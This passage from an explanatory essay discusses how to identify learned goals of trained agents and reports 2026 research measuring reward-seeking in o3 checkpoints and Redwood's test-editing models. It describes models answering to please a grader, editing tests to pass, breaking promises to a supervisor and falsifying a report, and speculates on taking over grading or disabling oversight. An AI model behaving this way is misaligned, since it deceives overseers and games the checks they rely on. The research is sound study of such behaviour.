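This approach finds only differences that occur in the unlabelled data. If the coin is at the end of every new level, the data can't distinguish the two goals. With two outputs, the approach also produces at most two candidates, so a hypothesis such as "move right, even through a wall" could easily be missing. The algorithm that generates the candidates has its own inductive biases, so it may miss a feature that the agent uses.

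### Finding features inside the network

Interpretability research, which studies a network's internal workings, can reveal features that the agent itself uses. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examines a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. By eye, the researchers found 11 channels whose values followed the cheese's position.

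To check whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. This changed the agent's most probable action at the deciding square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Increasing a single number in one of the channels often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

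The theorem about goals and planners covers only the agent's ordinary behaviour, so interventions like this provide evidence outside its scope. If changing one internal location redirects a whole route, the network is probably using that location as a target. This is evidence against the planner that ignores its reward and outputs a fixed policy, but it does not rule out the opposite goal paired with the opposite planner, which could respond to the change in the same way.

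The method is less proven as a source of new candidates. The researchers already suspected that the agent cared about cheese, so they knew what to look for. They also missed part of the mechanism, since moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels did. Someone would first have to recognise what a channel responds to before using the method on a feature such as keys in a display.

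### Leaving room for a goal that is not on the list

A tester can also include the hypothesis "none of these". Without it, suppose the list for CoinRun contains only "reach the coin" and "reach the end wall", and the tester uses the level with the permeable wall. Each hypothesis gives a probability of 0.9 to its own outcome and 0.05 to each of the other two. The third outcome, which neither hypothesis favours, is that the agent carries on through the wall. If that happens in every episode, both hypotheses fit the results equally badly, so Bayes' rule leaves them at 50% each however many episodes the tester runs.

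The tester can add a "none of these" hypothesis that starts with a probability of 5% and gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. Its probability rises to 26% after one episode in which the agent carries on, 70% after two, and 94% after three. The tester then knows to look for another goal, and the recordings of the agent running through the wall suggest one.

Langosco and colleagues use a related idea to distinguish agents with a goal from "devices", their term for policies considered without any goal. They compare how probable a run is on average across many possible goals with how probable it is on average across many possible policies. In a small grid where every accessible square was a possible goal, this method gave a policy that went to the wrong square an over 99.9% probability of being an agent, and a policy that got stuck about 7%.

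If the list of goals were shorter, the test might classify a competent agent as a device because its goal was missing, so a "device" result would not prove that the agent had no goal. The result also depends on how the tester assigns probability to unlisted possibilities. If the tester spreads the probability for "none of these" over a vast number of possible runs, a listed goal that fits badly can still score higher than "none of these". Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

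### Reward-level difficulties that return

Writing learned goals as reward functions brings back the problem that rescaled and shaped rewards can express the same goal, so equivalent versions have to count as one hypothesis. The tester also needs to know how reliably the agent pursues its goal. Villin and colleagues assume this is known, and if the assumption is wrong, their guarantees hold only with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour. For a CoinRun agent, that error would be large if the hypothesised goal were the coin and smaller if it were what the agent actually pursues, but that requires the right goal to be on the list of hypotheses.

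Comparison policies can fail in new situations just as the original agent did. A policy trained to reach coins in 100 test levels may pursue something else in the next, so the tester has to check it again or train it further whenever the tests change. The same is true when the candidates come from an algorithm such as ACE, because the tester still needs a policy for each.

A developer again needs many seeds to make a claim about a training procedure instead of one finished model. If 29 models from the same procedure all lack a certain goal, the developer can be 95% confident that the goal arises in fewer than one run in ten. If the developer has tested only one model, they can rule out, at the same confidence, only goals that arise in more than 95% of runs.

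## When the learned goal is reward itself

An agent whose goal was reward would spare testers much of this work. They would not need to guess which colours or walls it had come to value, because it would do whatever it believed was rewarded, in new situations as well as familiar ones. The Boltzmann formula, which failed for the CoinRun agents, would then need just one change. If $B$ stands for the agent's beliefs about which reward is in force,

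$$\pi(a \mid s, B) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{R \sim B}\big[Q^*_R(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

The training reward affects the predicted behaviour of a reward-seeking agent only through the agent's beliefs. If developers changed the reward and the agent found out, it would change its behaviour without further training, whereas an agent that wanted coins would go on collecting them. "It pursues reward" is therefore a hypothesis about the agent's learned goal, just as "it pursues coins" is. Training on a reward does not necessarily produce an agent that pursues reward, and two agents that do can still behave differently if they have different beliefs about what is rewarded.

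Reward-seeking is also harder to train away than an ordinary proxy goal. An agent pursuing an ordinary proxy loses reward on any level where the proxy conflicts with the intended goal, but a reward-seeker loses none when training becomes more varied, as long as it can still work out what each level rewards.

### Agents that plan

Critics of Turner's argument that reward is not the optimization target point out that some algorithms search for reward by design. Their main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. Before each move it explores a tree of possible continuations, and a neural network estimates how good each position is. At each step of the exploration, it picks the move $a$ in position $s$ that maximises

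$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a),$$

where $Q$ is the average estimated value of the positions explored after that move and $u$ is a bonus for moves it has explored little. One critic describes the network as a mere store of earlier search results. Its errors matter less as the tree grows, and a complete tree would end in actual wins and losses, so the search converges on the moves that bring the most reward. When such programs are ahead, they give up pieces or territory to make the win safer, because their reward counts wins and ignores the margin.

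Turner agrees that a system which searches directly over rewards would optimise reward. But AlphaZero searches over a trained network's estimates, and he says this doesn't mean that the whole system cares about the reward signal. It might care about something that accompanied reward in training, such as winning. His essay analysed only algorithms that do not plan, but he thinks its lesson applies more widely.

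The sacrifices are good evidence that AlphaZero does not pursue pieces for their own sake. They cannot show whether it pursues wins or the reward signal, because the two always occur together, as the coin and the reward do in CoinRun. The critic has a good case that AlphaZero pursues what its reward function scores highly, and Turner is right that its play is no evidence that it pursues the signal. The difference does not matter for predicting its next move.

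Another objection is that even an algorithm that does not plan can train a network that responds to reward. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which pays more often. If it receives no input, it may learn to pull the left lever, and it will keep pulling it if someone swaps the levers after training. Now suppose the network has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and was trained with frequent swaps. After a new swap, it can pull the wrong lever a few times and then switch, even though its weights stay fixed.

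The switch can even match ideal Bayesian reasoning. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time, the bad one 20%, and the probability of a swap just before the next pull is 1 in 1,000. Each failure is four times as likely after a swap. Five failures in a row multiply the odds of a swap by $4^5 = 1{,}024$, which makes a swap slightly more likely than not.

The agent that followed a misleading bot past coloured spheres could also observe its rewards, yet it kept collecting penalties. The expert it followed in training had always been right, so the agent never needed to check its rewards. Whether an agent uses information about reward seems to depend on whether training made that information useful.

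### Reward-seeking in language models

Language models start reinforcement learning with a concept of reward, and some of them now reason about how they are being scored. In July 2026, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research published a method for measuring how much this reasoning affects a model's behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be the process that scores the model in training, a test's scoring program, or a monitor that watches the model in use. A well-known boat-racing agent that circled for points instead of finishing the race does not count as reward-seeking, because it could do this without any concept of being scored.

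In one transcript, a user asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (a copy saved partway through training) for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. The researchers picked this transcript for its clarity, but they also report rates across tests designed to elicit reward-seeking. In those tests, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. At least 7% of transcripts therefore contained such an action without open reasoning about the grader, and someone who relied on the model's written reasoning would have missed these cases.

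Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable test. When the researchers did this with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. A model that cares about users would do that, but so would a reward-seeker that expected the real grader to reward siding with the user. Any out-of-distribution test has this weakness if the model recognises it as a test.

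### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, a technique called synthetic document finetuning. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including articles, memos and training manuals. One set described a world where OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code that uses list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) than to code that uses for-loops. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model could not just imitate an example.

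Instilling one belief at a time did not work. In models the researchers had trained to please a particular party, behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. The models' reasoning showed that they inferred what their own party wanted from what the documents said about another, which the researchers call belief transfer. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that a fictional EU regulation required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions. A model whose only goal was to serve users could similarly infer that users like whatever the grader rewards.

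To prevent this, they gave each model two conflicting beliefs. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain feature and that another authority prefers its opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If $p_1$ is the rate at which the first copy's code has the feature and $p_2$ is the rate for the second copy, the measure of reward-seeking is the difference between their log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

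A positive gap means the model follows the grader. Log-odds give proper weight to changes near 0% and 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% doubles the odds, while a rise from 50% to 60% increases them by half. Log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, so the researchers add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts.

The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which was a control because it should matter little to a coding model. Besides comprehensions, the documents covered the choice between single and double quotation marks and between two styles of handling errors. These are matters of taste, so a model has little reason of its own to prefer either option.

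Both copies come from the same training run, so a hypothesis that specifies only their training reward makes the same prediction for both. The test compares hypotheses about the learned goal, such as "it does what the grader rewards" and "it does what users want", which predict opposite changes when the beliefs are swapped.

### Models with known targets

To check that the gap measures what it should, the researchers made three models with known targets from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. For each, they instructed gpt-oss-120b to serve one party (the grader, users or the leadership) and kept the runs in which it did. They then rewrote the reasoning in those runs so that pleasing this party appeared to be the model's own wish, and trained a model on the edited runs.

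On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the right party for all three models. For example, the grader-pleasing model used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users did not than when the preferences were reversed. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader over users. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the training moved the gap towards users on all four sets but did not always reverse it.

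Comparing two versions of a model is therefore safer than interpreting a single gap. If the documents about the grader were more persuasive than the others, that would bias every gap, but the bias would largely cancel out in a comparison. The researchers also revised their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean either that the model was indifferent to the grader or that the recipe had failed.

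A more independent check used two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Redwood had used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks that the models could pass by editing the tests, and both learned to do so. The average gap in favour of the grader, measured as a difference in how often the models used comprehensions, rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's staff had already judged that gpt-oss-120b had become the more strongly reward-seeking of the two.

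This result was not guaranteed. The same team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), notes that a model can exploit loopholes out of habit, such as by always skipping difficult tests, without considering how anyone scores it. But the invented documents did not mention the loopholes these models had exploited, and a habit of editing tests would not change how a model builds lists. The wider gap therefore suggests that training taught the models something more general about satisfying graders.

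### Reward-seeking during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a single o3 capabilities training run with no safety training. Each checkpoint required 36 finetuned copies, one for each combination of three coding features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. The gaps in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little.

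The rise might have occurred only because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better. The flat gaps between the other authorities do not rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap however well it had learned both beliefs. Højmark and colleagues separately examined this and other explanations, such as longer reasoning, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise. The rise was clear on the short Python tasks and in a test about promises, but results were mixed in the other two main sets.

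The researchers also used the promise test to study honesty. The model has a coding task that requires a restricted file-editing tool, but to get the access it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other the reverse. The table shows the share of about 300 runs in which the model made the promise and broke it. The log-odds gaps are calculated from these rounded rates.

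| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Believing that the grader rewards completion made the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise roughly double, and the late checkpoint's odds increase by a factor of about 67. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report.

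The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards completion made little difference. The belief that the grader rewards honesty nearly eliminated the promise-breaking. The leadership's demand for honesty does not explain the drop, because the copy that broke its promise 87% of the time had learned about that demand too.

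Each of these rates comes from a single finetuned copy. When the researchers repeated a different condition five times on a smaller model, the results varied by up to six points, and the true variation is probably larger because the five sets of documents overlapped heavily. Variation of this size cannot explain the late checkpoint's 78-point gap, but the early checkpoint's 16-point gap is less certain.

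These findings apply to the kinds of task that the researchers tested, mostly short coding problems. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, since a model might think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that models get before release, so the rates are not estimates for the released o3. All four checkpoints come from one run, so another random seed might not have produced the same rise.

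Developers could not have learned how much the model in that run sought reward by looking up the training reward, because the early and late checkpoints came from the same training process and differed mainly in how long they had been trained. In the two-level model, longer training shifted probability towards the goal of satisfying the grader. Once a model has that goal, its beliefs about the grader become very informative, so anyone testing it needs to find out what those beliefs are.

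### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A toy model from 2026 gives one explanation for why reinforcement learning might produce reward-seekers. It divides a model's attempts at tasks into those in which it reasons about reward and those in which it relies on local skills, meaning methods that work in one environment. In environment $i$, the average reward is

$$J_i = p_i\, s_i + (1 - p_i)\, l_i,$$

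where $p_i$ is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, $s_i$ is the average reward of such attempts, and $l_i$ is the average reward of the others. Training makes reward-seeking more common wherever $s_i$ is greater than $l_i$.

The difficulty is that reward-seeking starts out rare. If $p$ is 1 in 1,000, nearly all the practice goes to local skills, which may become just as good before reward-seeking has had time to spread. Suppose training follows the gradient of average reward at a learning rate $A$. The log-odds of $p$ then rise at the rate $A\,p(1-p)(s-l)$. For small $p$ this means that

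$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big(\frac{1}{p}\Big) \approx -A\,(s-l).$$

For reward-seeking to take over, $1/p$ has to fall from 1,000 to nearly 1 while $s$ is still greater than $l$. If the local skills catch up after $1/p$ has fallen by only 20, reward-seeking stops growing at 1 attempt in 980, up from 1 in 1,000.

More environments can change this outcome if reward-seeking carries over from one to another. Suppose training in each environment also passes on a share $c$ of its effect on reward-seeking to every other environment. With $N$ similar environments, the total effect in each one is multiplied by

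$$1 + (N-1)\,c.$$

If $c$ is 0.5 and local skills do not carry over at all, 100 environments multiply the effect by 50.5. $1/p$ could then fall by 1,010 before the local skills catch up, which is enough for reward-seeking to take over. Training has to be more varied for this to happen when reward-seeking is rarer at the start. If it had started in 1 attempt in 10,000, it would need about 1,000 environments to take over.

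Simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed in difficulty and similarity gave the same general pattern. They relied on two questionable assumptions: that reward-seeking starts with an advantage on average, and that it carries over to other environments at least as well as local skills do. Arithmetic, for instance, is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. If such general skills carry over well, more environments would strengthen them too. The model also doesn't penalize reward-seeking for the extra reasoning it may require.

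Turner suggested in 2022 that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward, and the toy model identifies quantities researchers would need to measure to find out. The o3 results fit the model but support it only weakly, because the experiment followed one run over time and did not compare runs with different numbers of environments. Training language models on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments in separate runs and measuring the gap after each would be a much more direct test.

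### Three motives for scoring well

Models with different goals can behave identically in training, so a model that scores well and exploits loopholes when it finds them is not necessarily a reward-seeker. It may have proxy goals, such as making tests pass and sounding agreeable, that together earn high reward in training. Or it may have a long-term aim, such as gaining influence, and score well because this helps it reach deployment with that aim intact.

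| Motive | If its beliefs about the grader change | If no grader can affect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward itself | Does what it now believes is rewarded | Has nothing definite to aim at |
| A bundle of proxies | Mostly keeps its habits | Keeps its habits |
| A long-term aim | Does what it now believes is rewarded, if this serves the aim | Pursues the aim openly |

The contrastive method addresses the middle column. The late o3 checkpoint's behaviour is evidence against a simple bundle of proxies, because proxies such as passing tests would not lead a model to change its quotation marks when it learned of a grader's preference. A bundle could include a habit of following any scoring rules the model knows about, but a model with that habit would already be close to a reward-seeker as Højmark and colleagues define one.

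Their definition deliberately includes models that seek reward as a means to something else, so the large gap in the late checkpoint does not show whether satisfying the grader is its final goal. The same method might help distinguish the two cases if researchers could convince a model that its scores would be recorded but would never affect its training or use. A model that valued scores for their own sake would still try to get them, while one with a long-term aim would have no reason to. But the model would have to believe a much stranger claim than one about coding style, and if it didn't believe it, its behaviour would reveal little.

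Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seeking in a broader family of motives, in which an AI may want a high reward for the current episode, strong reinforcement of each action, or to be deployed regardless of its reward. Because these goals are simple and work across many training environments, *Fitness-Seekers* considers the alternatives about as plausible as ordinary reward-seeking, if not more so. The different motives lead to different predictions. An AI that wanted to be deployed might accept a lower score on a test if a high one would make its developers think it was dangerous, whereas an AI that wanted a high reward for the episode would not.

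The motive also affects what a more capable model would do. A reward-seeker would have reason to use any new opportunity to secure reward, including by taking control of the grading process. An AI with a long-term aim might disable its oversight or influence how developers train its successors. A model that learned only a collection of habits suited to its training environments is less likely to produce a competent plan of a kind that training never rewarded.

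### Turner's criteria for a reward optimizer

In December 2025 Turner made two predictions about reward optimizers and published the conditions under which he would consider each one wrong. The first is that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer. A counterexample has to come from a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major lab or a credible replication, so the July 2026 report qualifies as a source. The counterexample also has to meet three conditions.

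The results do not meet the requirement that the system choose a higher reward over completing the task when it cannot have both, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks. The coding-style tests do not offer this choice, since the model completes the task in either style. The 87% figure does not count either, because the grader in that condition rewards completing the task. The opposite condition comes closer to offering the choice. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task done, it broke its promise in only 9% of runs, and in most of the others it presumably left the task unfinished. But an honest model would do the same, and two tests of honesty are not a varied set of tasks. In the tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, the rate of actions aimed at the grader was 39–42%, well below 70%.

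The behaviour must also come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of it. The o3 results meet this condition fairly well. OpenAI was training for capabilities, the invented documents contained no demonstrations, and the gap grew during the run. Finetuning on documents is arguably not part of standard reinforcement learning, but the documents alone do not explain the late checkpoint's behaviour, because the early checkpoint was trained on the same kind of documents and responded much less.

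Finally, the system must try to influence the reward signal, for example by tampering with the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. A model that uses single quotes because it believes they score better does not change the grader. The late o3 checkpoint deceived a supervisor who controlled access to a tool, but it expected its reward to come from a separate grader. Some o3 checkpoints searched for grading scripts and read them, which is also not tampering.

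Redwood's models are a harder case because they learned to edit tests. Whether this counts as influencing the reward signal depends on whether the tests are considered part of the reward function or part of the work it scores. Readers of Turner's predictions raised the same question about a model that was asked to write faster code and instead overwrote the timer. Even if the tests are considered part of the reward function, Redwood's models fall short of having reward as their goal, because they seldom edited the tests. After the training on invented documents, gpt-oss-120b edited the test file in 2% of runs and Kimi in 13%.

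The July 2026 results therefore do not refute Turner's first prediction, because they meet only one of the three conditions for doing so. Refuting his second prediction would require refuting the first and also showing that the cause was not what the model had learned about AI from its training text. Researchers could show this by reproducing the result in a model that had never seen text about AI, showing that it persists after they remove the stereotype of the misbehaving AI, or tracing it to reinforcement learning alone. Højmark and colleagues did none of these, and their models had all trained on text in which AI systems pursue reward.

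The tampering requirement, which was not part of Turner's 2022 definition of a reward optimizer, makes these predictions easier to uphold. A model could break a promise whenever it believed the grader would reward it for doing so, as the late o3 checkpoint usually did, and still meet neither the old definition nor the new conditions.
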